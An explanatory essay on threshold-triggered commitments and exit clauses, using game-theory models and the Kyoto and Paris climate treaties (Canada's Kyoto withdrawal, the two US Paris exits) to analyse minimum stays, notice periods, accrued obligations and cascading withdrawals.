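# When a signatory leaves a threshold-triggered commitment: exit clauses, notice periods and the risk of collapse

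## How a threshold-triggered commitment takes effect and how it can end

A threshold-triggered commitment is a pledge that binds its signatories only once a stated number or share of parties, called the activation threshold, has joined. Almost all international environmental treaties have such a threshold, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). The two best-known climate treaties, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, both have one. After these treaties took effect, Canada left Kyoto and the United States left Paris twice.

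To create a treaty of this kind, negotiators agree a text that sets the obligation and the threshold, and governments sign it. Each government then ratifies the treaty, meaning that its national authorities accept the text as binding. The treaty enters into force when enough governments have ratified it. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) treats ratification as a conditional commitment, in which a country gives up the option of doing less than the treaty's minimum only if enough others ratify too. If too few do, the agreement is void and even the countries that ratified are not bound by it.

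### Removing the fear of acting alone

Economists call the simplest version of this device an assurance contract, an agreement to contribute only if enough others do. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with the example of a flood. A river is rising, and only a dike at least six feet high will hold it. Each resident decides whether to help build it. Helping alone costs a resident 100 and achieves nothing. If everybody helps, each ends up with 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build ends up with 950, because his house stays dry without his having to dig. Each resident is therefore better off staying at home whatever the others do, and if everyone reasons that way, the town floods.

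Tabarrok separates two motives for staying at home. One is the fear of wasting effort on a dike that nobody else will finish, and the other is the wish to free ride on a dike that others will finish anyway. Fear alone might keep everyone at home in a town where no one would knowingly free ride but no one knows this about the neighbours. The same fear arises with proposals for a conditional pause among frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level then existing). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) observes that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

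Now the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the job, so nobody can lose 100 any more. If the mayor instead said that work would start only if every resident joined, staying at home would earn nothing either.

| When work starts | Payoff for helping when the others do not | Payoff for staying at home when the others help | Payoff when everyone helps |
|---|---|---|---|
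| No condition | −100 | 950 | 900 |
| Once enough people gather | 0 | 950 | 900 |
| Only if everyone joins | 0 | 0 | 900 |

The middle row is the ordinary threshold. It removes the fear but not the incentive to free ride, because 950 is still more than 900. The bottom row deals with both, but a single refusal is enough to flood the town, and anyone who expects a refusal has no reason to go and sign. Tabarrok's remedy is a bonus, which the organiser pays to everyone who signed if the drive falls short, so that signing is worthwhile even for someone who expects the drive to fail. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which contracts of this type increased the supply of public goods. The bonus affects only the decision to sign, though, because the organiser owes nobody a bonus once the drive succeeds.

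### Why the protection covers joining but not staying

Building a dike takes one burst of work, and the mayor can count the participants before it starts, but a climate treaty or an industry pact requires restraint year after year. Each signatory knew from the count at the start that enough others had joined, but that count doesn't keep them from leaving. After activation, each signatory again compares 950 with 900.

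In *Not It*, the economist David McEvoy models a game in which each contribution gives every player a benefit b and costs the contributor c. The cost is larger than the contributor's own benefit but smaller than the group's total benefit. With s members, each member earns bs − c and each outsider earns bs (leaving out a constant that everyone receives). The smallest coalition worth having has the smallest s for which bs is at least c.

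Suppose b is 4 and c is 10. Two members would each lose 2, and three would each gain 2, so the minimum is three. If five have joined, each earns 20 − 10 = 10. If one leaves and the other four carry on, the leaver earns 16. It gains 6, which is c − b, because it saves its cost of 10 and loses only the 4 that its own contribution returned to it. Any of the remaining four can then make the same calculation. But when only three members are left, each has a reason to stay, because if one leaves, the other two stop contributing and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2.

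Slack is the number of signatories, or the share they represent, above the minimum needed to keep the pledge binding on those who remain. A signatory is pivotal if its departure alone would take the pledge below that minimum. In McEvoy's model, every member wants to leave while there is slack, and none wants to leave once all of them are pivotal.

That result depends on the others really stopping. In the vast majority of cases, the threat to do nothing below the minimum is not credible, according to *International Climate Change Agreements*, a review by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The review adds that membership usually exceeds the minimum anyway, so from the start some members could leave without taking it below that number. The threshold then helps countries coordinate on joining but does little to deter free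 riding.

In theoretical models, the size of a coalition can depend heavily on whether countries can leave. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) models countries that join and leave a coalition in sequence. When they can leave freely, the process can settle on a coalition of two but never on a larger one. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) puts the maximum at three participants in a standard version of the problem. In *The Making of International Environmental Agreements*, by contrast, a ratification threshold can bring even all countries into an agreement. But in that model, a country that has ratified cannot go back below the agreed minimum once the treaty is in force, and has no later stage at which to leave. A threshold can assemble a large group if joining is binding, which depends on the exit clause.

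Real treaties do have more than two or three members. A copy of the United Nations status list in vLex's *Paris Agreement* (2015) shows 191 parties. One explanation is in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), where the model can sustain full cooperation among about 200 countries only when the total gains from cooperating are small. If that explanation is right, a large membership is weak evidence that a demanding pledge would hold. The small numbers in the models should not be taken literally either, since most of them assume identical countries and leave out reputation, domestic law and everything else that deters countries from leaving. The models do establish that forming an agreement and keeping its members are separate problems that need separate explanations, a point that *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) makes about linked emissions-trading markets.

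### The Kyoto and Paris thresholds

Both climate treaties set two thresholds, 55 parties and 55 percent of emissions, but they measure the percentage against different totals.

Under Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol, at least 55 parties to the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention to which both treaties belong, had to ratify. They had to include enough Annex I parties (broadly, the industrialised countries and the former communist economies of Europe) to account for at least 55 per cent of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day after both conditions were met.

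This total leaves out every developing country, as well as methane and the other gases that the protocol also limits. It comes to about 13.7 billion tonnes, based on the figures that Annex I governments had reported by the day they adopted the protocol, 11 December 1997. Secondary accounts get this total wrong. McEvoy's paper, for example, gives the rule as 55 per cent of the parties and 55 per cent of total greenhouse gas emissions.

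The choice of Annex I countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions as the total determined who could block the Kyoto Protocol. The United States, which never ratified, accounted for 36.1 per cent of that total. The other Annex I countries accounted for 63.9 per cent, so the protocol could reach its 55 per cent threshold only if those that didn't ratify accounted for no more than 8.9 per cent. Russia, with 17.4 per cent, could therefore block it alone. Japan's 8.5 per cent was just too small to do so, and Canada had 3.3 per cent. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

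Article 21 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* required at least 55 parties to the convention, together accounting for at least an estimated 55 per cent of total global greenhouse gas emissions, to join before the treaty could take effect. The total covers all countries and all greenhouse gases. It uses the most up-to-date amounts that the parties had communicated on or before the date of adoption, 12 December 2015, so countries' figures may describe different years. The treaty was to enter into force thirty days after both thresholds were met, and it did so on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption.

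In both treaties the emissions total stays fixed even if emissions later change, and it is used only to decide when the treaty takes effect. Neither treaty specifies any consequence if the number of parties later falls below 55 or their share of that total falls below 55 per cent.

### Four ways a commitment ends for a party

Withdrawal is a signatory's formal departure from a pledge already in effect. Article 27 of the Kyoto Protocol and Article 28 of the Paris Agreement allow it on the same terms. A party may give written notice to the Secretary-General of the United Nations only after a minimum stay of three years, counted from the date the treaty entered into force for that party. It leaves after a notice period of one year from the date the Secretary-General receives the notice, or later if the notice names a later date. The party's obligations continue through the notice period.

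A party can also break the pledge and remain a member. For treaties, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the default rules for this case (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 60, a material breach (roughly, repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose) entitles the other parties to respond but does not end the treaty automatically. They may unanimously agree to suspend or terminate the treaty, either with the offender or among all parties. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as it might in a disarmament treaty, any other party may suspend its own performance.

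Economists disagree about whether withdrawal or non-compliance is harder to prevent. Barrett argues that the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had withdrawn, so a penalty heavy enough to deter withdrawal will also deter cheating. Harstad thinks compliance can be the harder problem. He reasons that countries decide on membership once, at the beginning, but decide whether to comply every day, and a country that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Barrett's reasoning holds if the others would detect a breach at once, but if detection takes a year or two, a member that wants out may prefer quiet non-compliance to a formal notice, and a harsh exit clause strengthens that preference.

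However strict a pledge's withdrawal clause is, if the pledge has fixed terms, a signatory can leave by declining to renew, without giving notice or breaching it. Kyoto's emission targets covered only 2008 to 2012 (Article 3, in the Dutch government's copy at Overheid.nl). Setting new ones required amending the protocol's list of targets, and Article 21(7) allows such an amendment only with the written consent of the country concerned. A country could therefore keep its target until the end of 2012, decline the next one and remain a party to a treaty that no longer limited its emissions.

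Lapse ends the commitment for everyone at once. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, in the United Nations (1980) Treaty Series, the parties can end a treaty whenever they all agree to do so, once they have consulted any state that has accepted the treaty but is not yet a party. A pledge can also contain a reversion rule, which settles what happens to the remaining signatories if membership falls below a stated level and may release them all. Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty without such a rule does not terminate merely because the number of parties has dropped below the number that brought it into force. A treaty that needed 55 parties to start can therefore continue with fewer, unless its drafters provided otherwise.

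### What a drafter has to decide

The exit rules involve five decisions, and it helps to take them in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. On what terms may a signatory leave? The drafter has to fix who may go, after what minimum stay, and which accrued obligations (duties that arose before the withdrawal took effect) the leaver still owes. Leaving the clause out is also a decision. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no exit clause has no right to withdraw unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies one.
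2. How much notice must it give? The others need time to react before the leaver's obligations end.
3. What happens to those who remain if membership falls below a stated level? The pledge can continue, lapse or do something in between, and the level need not equal the activation threshold.
4. Would one departure bring others? A cascade is a run of withdrawals in which each departure gives the next signatory its reason to leave. Testing for one means knowing how much slack there is, and slack has no definite size until the drafter has set the level in the third decision.
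5. What should the remaining signatories do when a notice arrives? Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so they may still have something to bargain over.

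## Deciding who may leave and what they still owe

A drafter can let signatories leave at any time, only for stated reasons, only after a minimum period, or not at all. The choice affects who signs as well as who stays. It doesn't settle what a leaver still owes, which became the main legal dispute after Canada left the Kyoto Protocol.

### Four kinds of exit clause

Supporters of free exit argue that it draws in signatories who would otherwise refuse, and lets them promise more. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer defends lawful exit in *Exiting Treaties*. *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (Opinio Juris, 2005), a review of that article, endorses the argument that departures sometimes help the international legal system to function. On this view, an exit clause works like insurance. A signatory that doesn't know how burdensome compliance will be can still join, because it can limit its losses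 by leaving.

Suppose a five-year pledge is worth 3 a year to a company, net of costs, if compliance proves cheap, but loses it 5 a year if compliance proves expensive. The chances are equal, the company learns which it is during the first year, and once it leaves it neither gains nor loses. (The numbers are invented.)

| Earliest exit | Five-year total if compliance is cheap | Total if it is expensive | Average |
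|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 15 | −5 | 5 |
| After two years | 15 | −10 | 2.5 |
| After four years | 15 | −20 | −2.5 |
| Never | 15 | −25 | −5 |

The company would sign if it could leave after one or two years, but not if it had to stay for four. Kyoto's terms require four years, because a party must stay for at least three before giving a year's notice.

But a signatory that could easily comply can use the same clause. In McEvoy's example, a member gained 6 by leaving while the others carried on, although its circumstances had not changed. Free exit therefore both insures against bad luck and permits free riding, and the remaining signatories may not be able to tell whether a member left because of bad luck or to free ride.

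Few states use these clauses. *Why Canada should not withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol* (Bankes, 2011) described withdrawal from a multilateral environmental agreement as almost unheard of, even though clauses permitting it were very common. One possible explanation, which *Why did Canada withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol?* (Fjellvang, 2015) takes from the "enforcement school" of political scientists, is that most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway, so few have a reason to leave. If so, the rarity of withdrawal from undemanding treaties is weak evidence that free exit is harmless when a pledge demands a lot of its signatories.

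The best-known clause that requires a reason is Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must describe those events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The argument for such a clause is that it allows exit in emergencies but forces an opportunist to defend a weak excuse in public. Its weakness is that the leaving state judges its own reasons. North Korea invoked the clause when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. A drafter who wants the reasons to have legal force must let someone else, such as an arbitrator, judge them, and must define the events narrowly enough for that judge to check whether they happened.

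No one has to rule on whether a minimum stay has been met, because it depends only on the date. Dufour (2012), in *Le retrait du Canada du Protocole de Kyoto et le droit international*, reads the Kyoto Protocol's three-year minimum as ensuring that states had time to put measures in place and meet their targets at least in part. The starting date matters as much as the length. Kyoto's three years ran from the protocol's entry into force on 16 February 2005, so they expired for the original parties on 16 February 2008. The emission targets applied from 1 January 2008 to 31 December 2012. The minimum stay therefore covered the years of preparation but less than seven weeks of the target period. If it had run until the final assessment of the targets, Canada could not have left when it did.

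The case for barring exit is strongest where one departure would defeat the purpose for everyone, or where the pledge protects people who have no say in whether their government leaves. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave it in 1997, the UN Secretary-General took the view that it needed the consent of all the other parties. But under such a rule, cautious parties don't sign, as in the last row of the table, and those that regret joining may quietly break the pledge instead of leaving.

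### The default rules, and why companies can't rely on them

For states, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties fills some gaps that drafters leave. Article 54 lets a party withdraw on the terms in the treaty, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 generally rules out withdrawal where the treaty has no exit clause.

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it. Withdrawal does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the parties created "through the execution of the treaty" before the withdrawal took effect. These rules apply unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise.

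None of this binds companies, because the Vienna Convention applies only to treaties between states. A pact among companies depends on its own wording and on the contract law that governs it. If a contract has no end date and no exit clause, English and American courts will often let a party terminate it on reasonable notice, whereas a state would normally have to stay in a treaty with no exit clause. A joint public statement may not be a contract, in which case a company can usually abandon it without owing the other signatories anything. Companies that want Article 70's division between future duties and accrued ones have to write it into a binding agreement.

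### Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002 with a target of keeping its average emissions over 2008 to 2012 at 6 per cent below the 1990 level. By 2009 its emissions were 17 per cent above that level, according to government figures that Dufour cites. The projection for the whole period was 21 per cent above, according to a letter from the chairman of one branch of the protocol's Compliance Committee in UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2012). Canada had told reviewers that it did not plan to make significant use of the protocol's trading mechanisms, which would have let it cover the gap with other countries' reductions.

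Fjellvang attributes the decision to leave mainly to sharply rising compliance costs, a change of government, and resistance from the oil-producing provinces. The Conservatives, who took office in 2006, had opposed ratification and said they would not implement the protocol. After they won a majority in May 2011, they no longer needed other parties' votes.

Withdrawal required one year's notice, so a country that wanted to leave before the commitment period closed at the end of 2012 had to give notice before the end of 2011. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011, and its membership ended on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the period closed.

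In July 2012 a Canadian court found Canada's decision to withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol lawful, as JURIST's *Canada court finds decision to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol legal* (2012) reported. Dufour reaches the same conclusion under international law. The protocol gave Canada the right to leave after three years, and Canada followed the procedure.

### Whether staying would have cost C$14 billion

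Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, justified withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol partly by the money it would save. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Canada becoming a climate change renegade?* reported the government's position that Canada faced "penalties equivalent to C$14 billion" for missing its target. Kent's full statement, which accompanies Maclean's *Canada out of Kyoto*, more carefully calls the C$14 billion a "transfer" from Canadian taxpayers to other countries, and presents it as the alternative to steps such as taking every vehicle off Canada's roads.

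Kyoto's compliance rules included no fines. As Fjellvang describes them, a party that had exceeded its limit got 100 days to make up the shortfall, for instance by buying carbon units, each covering one tonne of emissions. If it still fell short, the Compliance Committee's enforcement branch would deduct the missing tonnes, plus 30 per cent, from its allowance for the next period. The branch would also suspend the party's right to sell units and require a plan for meeting its target. Elizabeth May, the leader of Canada's Green Party, therefore argued in *Kent's clever wording on Kyoto* that the protocol could not make Canada spend "a single dime".

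The C$14 billion makes sense as an estimate of the cost of complying at the last minute, which is how KAIROS Canada's *Kyoto Withdrawal Diminishes Canada* interprets it. Canada's base-year emissions were about 594 million tonnes. The gap between 21 per cent above that level and 6 per cent below it is 27 per cent of base-year emissions each year, or about 800 million tonnes over five years. At C$14 billion, covering the gap would have cost about C$17 a tonne. A lower estimate of $6.7 billion, on the website Science 2.0, works out to about $8 a tonne, and Bankes observed at the time that the weak world economy had depressed carbon prices. Kent's figure was a possible, though perhaps high, price for buying compliance, but Canada faced no such penalty for failing to comply.

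Canada would have received a smaller emissions allowance in the second commitment period. Its five annual gaps of 27 per cent add up to 135 per cent of one year's base emissions, and the 30 per cent surcharge raises that to about 176 per cent. The second period eventually ran for eight years, from 2013 to 2020, so the deduction would have come to about 22 per cent of base emissions a year. If Canada had accepted the same 6 per cent target again, it would have had to cut emissions from well above the base-year level to an average of about 28 per cent below it, or buy units for the difference.

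But this consequence applied only to a country that took a second target. Bankes expected that if Canada stayed, it would ask for a target soft enough to absorb the deduction. Canada could also have declined a second target, leaving nothing to deduct from. Withdrawal therefore saved Canada very little money that it could have been forced to pay, but it did avoid an official finding that Canada had broken its commitment. Bankes concluded that the government would rather be criticized for leaving than for missing its target, and two of the people Fjellvang interviewed thought that staying in and not complying would have looked less honest than leaving.

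### Whether Canada still owed its target

Canada could still have owed something even though nobody could collect it. Bankes correctly states the general rule that a state withdrawing from a treaty escapes future obligations but not those that have already accrued. He cites Article 71 of the Vienna Convention for this, but the rule for withdrawal is in Article 70. Article 71 has very similar wording about past obligations, but it concerns treaties that conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that no treaty may override it.

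The main dispute is whether Canada's duty to meet its target had accrued by 15 December 2012. Bankes sees a strong argument that it had not, which would mean Canada left before it could be in breach. The protocol limited a country's total emissions over five years, and there was no total to compare with that limit until the five years were over.

Dufour thinks the duty to cut emissions was continuous. Cuts take years of action, so she compares the duty to a lease, which a party performs day by day. Ending a lease early cancels only the obligations for the remaining days. Canada therefore had to work towards its target until the day it left, and on a proportional calculation the 15 days that remained (by her count) could excuse a shortfall of only 0.82 per cent. She concludes that Canada breached the protocol and that all the other parties could hold it responsible under international law.

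Dufour also considers whether Canada abused its right to withdraw by using it to gain an undue advantage or avoid an obligation, rather than to end its consent for the future. She concludes that it did not, despite first appearances, because the withdrawal was not retroactive and so did not really free Canada from the obligation. Her argument that the withdrawal was lawful therefore depends on its failure to achieve what the government wanted.

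If Bankes's argument is right, any country that is going to miss a five-year target can avoid a breach by leaving just before the five years end. Dufour says this would deprive the protocol of its effect. But her own reading requires a target for a partial period, such as four years and fifty weeks, and the protocol doesn't define one.

Article 70 leaves the matter open. UNFCCC's *Canada’s withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol and its effects on Canada’s reporting* (2014), a note by the treaty secretariat for the enforcement branch, gives two readings of "created through the execution of the treaty". The phrase may cover duties that the treaty's provisions impose, or only duties that arise from something a party did in performing the treaty. The article's drafters knew that opinions differed on the legal basis of such duties and chose not to take a position.

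The Compliance Committee never decided whether Canada was still bound by its target. While Canada was still a member, the committee's facilitative branch, which gives advice and early warnings, invited it to discuss its likely failure to meet the target. Canada replied in April 2012 that it would no longer be a party by the time the committee assessed compliance, so there was "little value in further engagement". The branch closed the matter in October 2012.

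The enforcement branch then spent two years on a smaller issue, whether Canada still had to file Kyoto's supplementary reports for the time when it had been a member. In July 2013 the branch's members could not agree to take the matter up. In September 2014 they thought it merited further consideration, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2014). They dropped it a year later, according to the next *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2015). The branch could act only on problems that expert reviewers raised in a review under the protocol, and the reviewers had examined Canada's latest submission under the rules of the parent climate convention, which have no such procedure.

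A ruling against Canada might have changed little anyway. According to the secretariat's note, the branch could have asked for a compliance plan but had no recourse if Canada refused to write one. It could have suspended Canada from emissions trading, but Canada had already lost its connection to the trading system. A drafter who wants accrued obligations to count therefore has to specify which duties survive, which body keeps authority over the leaver, and what that body can do.

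### Who followed Canada

No other country followed Canada in formally withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol during its first commitment period, and Fjellvang describes Canada as the only state to ratify the protocol and then leave.

Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties to the Kyoto Protocol but declined to take emission targets for the second period. They needed no exit clause, because their obligations to limit emissions ended with the first period. The committee's 2015 report lists reviews of all three countries' submissions under the protocol.

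Canada's exit does not explain most of this. Japan and Russia had announced in 2010, a year before Canada gave notice, that they would not take second targets. New Zealand announced its decision in November 2012, after Canada's notice, but the order of events alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Kent said that Kyoto's coverage had just fallen from under 30 per cent of global emissions to under 13 per cent, and that Canada produced 2 per cent. Canada's departure could therefore explain only about 2 points of a fall of roughly 17. If a treaty regulates withdrawal but not renewal, most of what its members promised may lapse even though nearly all of them remain parties.

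### Putting a price on exit

A country that leaves a treaty may lose future agreements with the other members, even if the treaty sets no penalty. The political scientist Averell Schmidt, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, finds that in the seven years after a withdrawal, the other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the country that left. This effect is hard to see in Canada's case. Fjellvang found critical statements from Britain and China but no sign that relations suffered outside climate policy, and the European Union and Canada reached a trade agreement in principle in October 2013. An average loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in a single country, and it may not do much to deter a government weighing billions of dollars in compliance costs.

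A drafter can state explicitly that some duties outlast membership. The secretariat's note gives two examples. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that leaves remains liable for the financial and contractual obligations that accrued while it was a party. Under the Espoo Convention, which requires environmental assessments of projects that could harm neighbouring countries, withdrawal doesn't affect assessments already begun by a notification or a request. Kyoto's drafters could similarly have required a party that leaves during a commitment period to meet its target in proportion to the time it was a member, report on that time, and remain under the committee's authority until it has done both.

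Under such a clause, somebody still has to collect from an unwilling former member. A forfeitable deposit avoids this problem because each signatory pays in advance, and an independent holder keeps the money if the signatory leaves early. To deter free riding, the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from leaving. In McEvoy's example that gain is 6 a year, so a member with four years left would need 24 at stake. The holder could return 6 each year as the remaining gain shrinks. In a pact between companies, the amount must also be defensible, since an English court, for example, may refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

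The objection to both devices is that they deter joining, for the same reason that easy exit encourages it. The company in the earlier example could leave after one year and expected to gain 5 on average. If it also had to forfeit a deposit when compliance proved expensive, its average gain would fall by half the deposit, because it expects to leave half the time. It therefore wouldn't sign if the deposit were above 10. That maximum and McEvoy's minimum of 24 come from separate examples, so they don't prove that a workable deposit is impossible. But the minimum deposit needed to keep a signatory in depends on how much it could gain by free riding, while the maximum it will accept depends on how much it fears unexpected costs, so the minimum could exceed the maximum.

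A drafter can ease the conflict by refunding the deposit when a signatory leaves for a listed reason that an arbitrator has confirmed. This restores the stated-reasons clause, but with a deposit at stake and an arbitrator, rather than the departing signatory, judging the reason. The drafter could instead allow a trial year with no deposit and require a large deposit afterward. The company in the example would then sign, learn its costs, and either leave without losing a deposit or pay it and commit. The drawback is that all signatories, including those with low costs, get the chance to leave at the same time.

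## Setting the notice period

The notice period determines how long a signatory must keep to its pledge after giving notice and how long the others have to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, while the Paris Agreement requires a year. Where a treaty permits withdrawal only by implication, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice.

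### What the remaining signatories need time for

The remaining signatories may want time to check that the leaver is still keeping its promises, and to bargain with it while it can still change its mind. They may also need time to adjust, for example by replacing the leaver's financial contributions. If the leaver is a state, a long enough notice period also gives voters a chance to elect a government that would rather stay.

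Some of these tasks take much longer than others. Bargaining can start on the day the notice arrives, but checking takes years under the Paris Agreement. *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, 2020) explains that countries report every two years, usually with figures at least two years old, and assumes that a review takes another year. On that schedule, a review finished in 2025 covers 2021 and 2022. A country that gives one year's notice will have left well before anyone reviews its conduct during that year. Adjusting national targets takes longer still, because countries set them every five years and each target applies to emissions several years ahead.

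A drafter therefore has to decide which of these tasks matter and estimate how long each takes. Faster reporting makes shorter notice workable. Members of a company pact who reported monthly could check a leaver's conduct within three months, whereas the parties to the Paris Agreement cannot do so within a year.

### The two United States exits from Paris

Both American exits from the Paris Agreement fell under Article 28, which sets a three-year minimum stay and a one-year notice period, but the first took more than three times as long as the second. In the table below, the dates when the second notice arrived and took effect come from the United Nations' formal notification of that exit, *United States of America* (2025). Most of the other dates come from a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

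| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in force for the United States | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
| Minimum stay ends | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| President announces the exit | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| United Nations receives notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Time from announcement to exit | 3 years 5 months | 1 year 1 week |

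President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement seven months after the agreement entered into force. Parties cannot give notice during the first three years, so his government had to wait another 29 months, and it gave notice on the first possible day. By the second withdrawal, in January 2025, the three years had passed and only the one-year notice period applied.

A minimum stay thus delays exit only in a signatory's first years. To make every new government face the same delay, a drafter has to build that delay into the notice period or let signatories leave only at fixed intervals, such as every fourth year.

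The United States could have left the Paris Agreement faster in 2017 by withdrawing from its parent convention, the UNFCCC. Under Article 28, a country that leaves the convention is also considered to have left the agreement, and the convention's own three-year minimum had expired in the 1990s. A notice under the convention in June 2017 would have ended both memberships by June 2018. If membership of a pledge depends on membership of another body, the drafter has to check that signatories can't avoid the pledge's minimum stay by leaving that body instead.

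The United States could leave the Paris Agreement no earlier than four years after the agreement entered into force, the length of a presidential term. *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, written before the first notice, pointed out that this date was the day after the next presidential election. The delay left it uncertain whether the United States would leave at all, which weakened the signal that its 2017 announcement sent to other countries.

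Joe Biden won that election, but he took office 77 days after the exit had taken effect. He accepted the agreement again on his first day, and the United States rejoined after 107 days outside. A notice period of fifteen months instead of twelve would still have been running when Biden took office, and he could have revoked the notice. A notice period meant to give a newly elected government that chance has to run until the government takes office.

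Rejoining the Paris Agreement takes 30 days, whereas leaving takes at least a year. Easy return limits the damage from a temporary exit, but it also makes leaving a less serious step, because a government knows that its successor can undo the decision. A country that rejoins must complete a new minimum stay before it can give notice again, which offsets this a little. After its return in 2021, the United States could not give notice until February 2024.

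### The exit from the climate convention

On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the UNFCCC as well. The notice period began only when the United Nations received the formal notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention. No country has left the convention before, as E&E News noted in *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026).

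Leaving the convention would slow a return to the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) noted this obstacle when 18 members of the House of Representatives travelled to that year's UN climate conference. A country that rejoins the convention becomes a party after 90 days and can join the Paris Agreement 30 days after that, so returning to both would take about four months instead of one.

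The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and the withdrawal or a later return could be challenged under domestic law. Such litigation could leave American membership uncertain beyond the current presidential term, according to a 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

### Whether other countries followed

The day before the second exit took effect, Marta Schaaf of Amnesty International warned in the organization's *Global* that it threatened "a race to the bottom". In 2017 the political scientist Jessica Green had written more hopefully in Duck of Minerva's *Duck Forum on Paris Withdrawal* that she expected the first exit to unite the other major emitters, though she conceded that it might embolden some laggards. Which view is right depends on whether one looks at membership, targets or money.

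The United States was the only country to have left the Paris Agreement when Friedman's *The United States officially leaves the Paris Climate Agreement* reported its second exit, and UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* counted 194 remaining parties that day. Every country that had been a party from the start could give notice from 4 November 2019, when the minimum stay expired, but only the United States did.

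A 2018 study by Pickering and colleagues, which Sælen and colleagues cite, named Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia as likely to defect. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia stayed. Turkey, which had signed but not ratified, joined in 2021 and hosted the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026.

Membership is a weak measure of effort, though, because countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement. Argentina has stayed in, but in 2026 it submitted a new target two years late, which *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) describes as looser than the old one. The new target allows net emissions of 375 million tonnes in both 2030 and 2035, according to Enerdata's *Argentina's NDC 3.0 caps net emissions at 375 MtCO2eq* (2026). That is about 7 per cent above the 349 million tonnes that Argentina's 2021 target allowed for 2030, even though each target under the agreement is supposed to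 go further than the last. The American exit may not have caused the change, because an Argentine government hostile to climate policy had come to power before the second American notice.

Countries' targets overall have neither collapsed nor improved much. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier. It finds that climate action has stalled for five years, so the stall began well before the second exit. It also lists Canada and New Zealand alongside the United States as countries that are rolling back policies.

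Actual emissions are somewhat more encouraging. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) cites a UN report finding that every other country among the top 20 economies either cut its emissions in 2025 or slowed their growth. The report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, estimates that the change in American policy will add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100, and the Climate Action Tracker attributes 0.06 to 0.07°C to the loss of the American targets. Both figures cover only what the United States itself stopped doing or promising, not any effect of its example on other countries.

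The Antalya conference failed to agree its main text. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The failure was therefore not a case of members competing to do less. Around 80 countries separately adopted a goal of getting 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035.

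Finance has fallen most. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculates that rich countries' pledges of public money for developing countries have dropped from about $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Most of the earlier pledges expired in 2025, and the United Kingdom is the only major donor that has announced a new one. Germany, France and Japan could still do so, and the drop in pledges does not yet mean that countries are spending less.

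The American exit is at most part of the explanation. Experts who spoke to Gabbatiss blamed conflict, tight budgets and the rise of the far right. The decline in aid also began before the exit. Total development aid fell by 8.5 per cent in 2024 and 23.3 per cent in 2025, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026). As with Kyoto's second targets, donors cut their commitments by letting old ones expire, which requires no notice.

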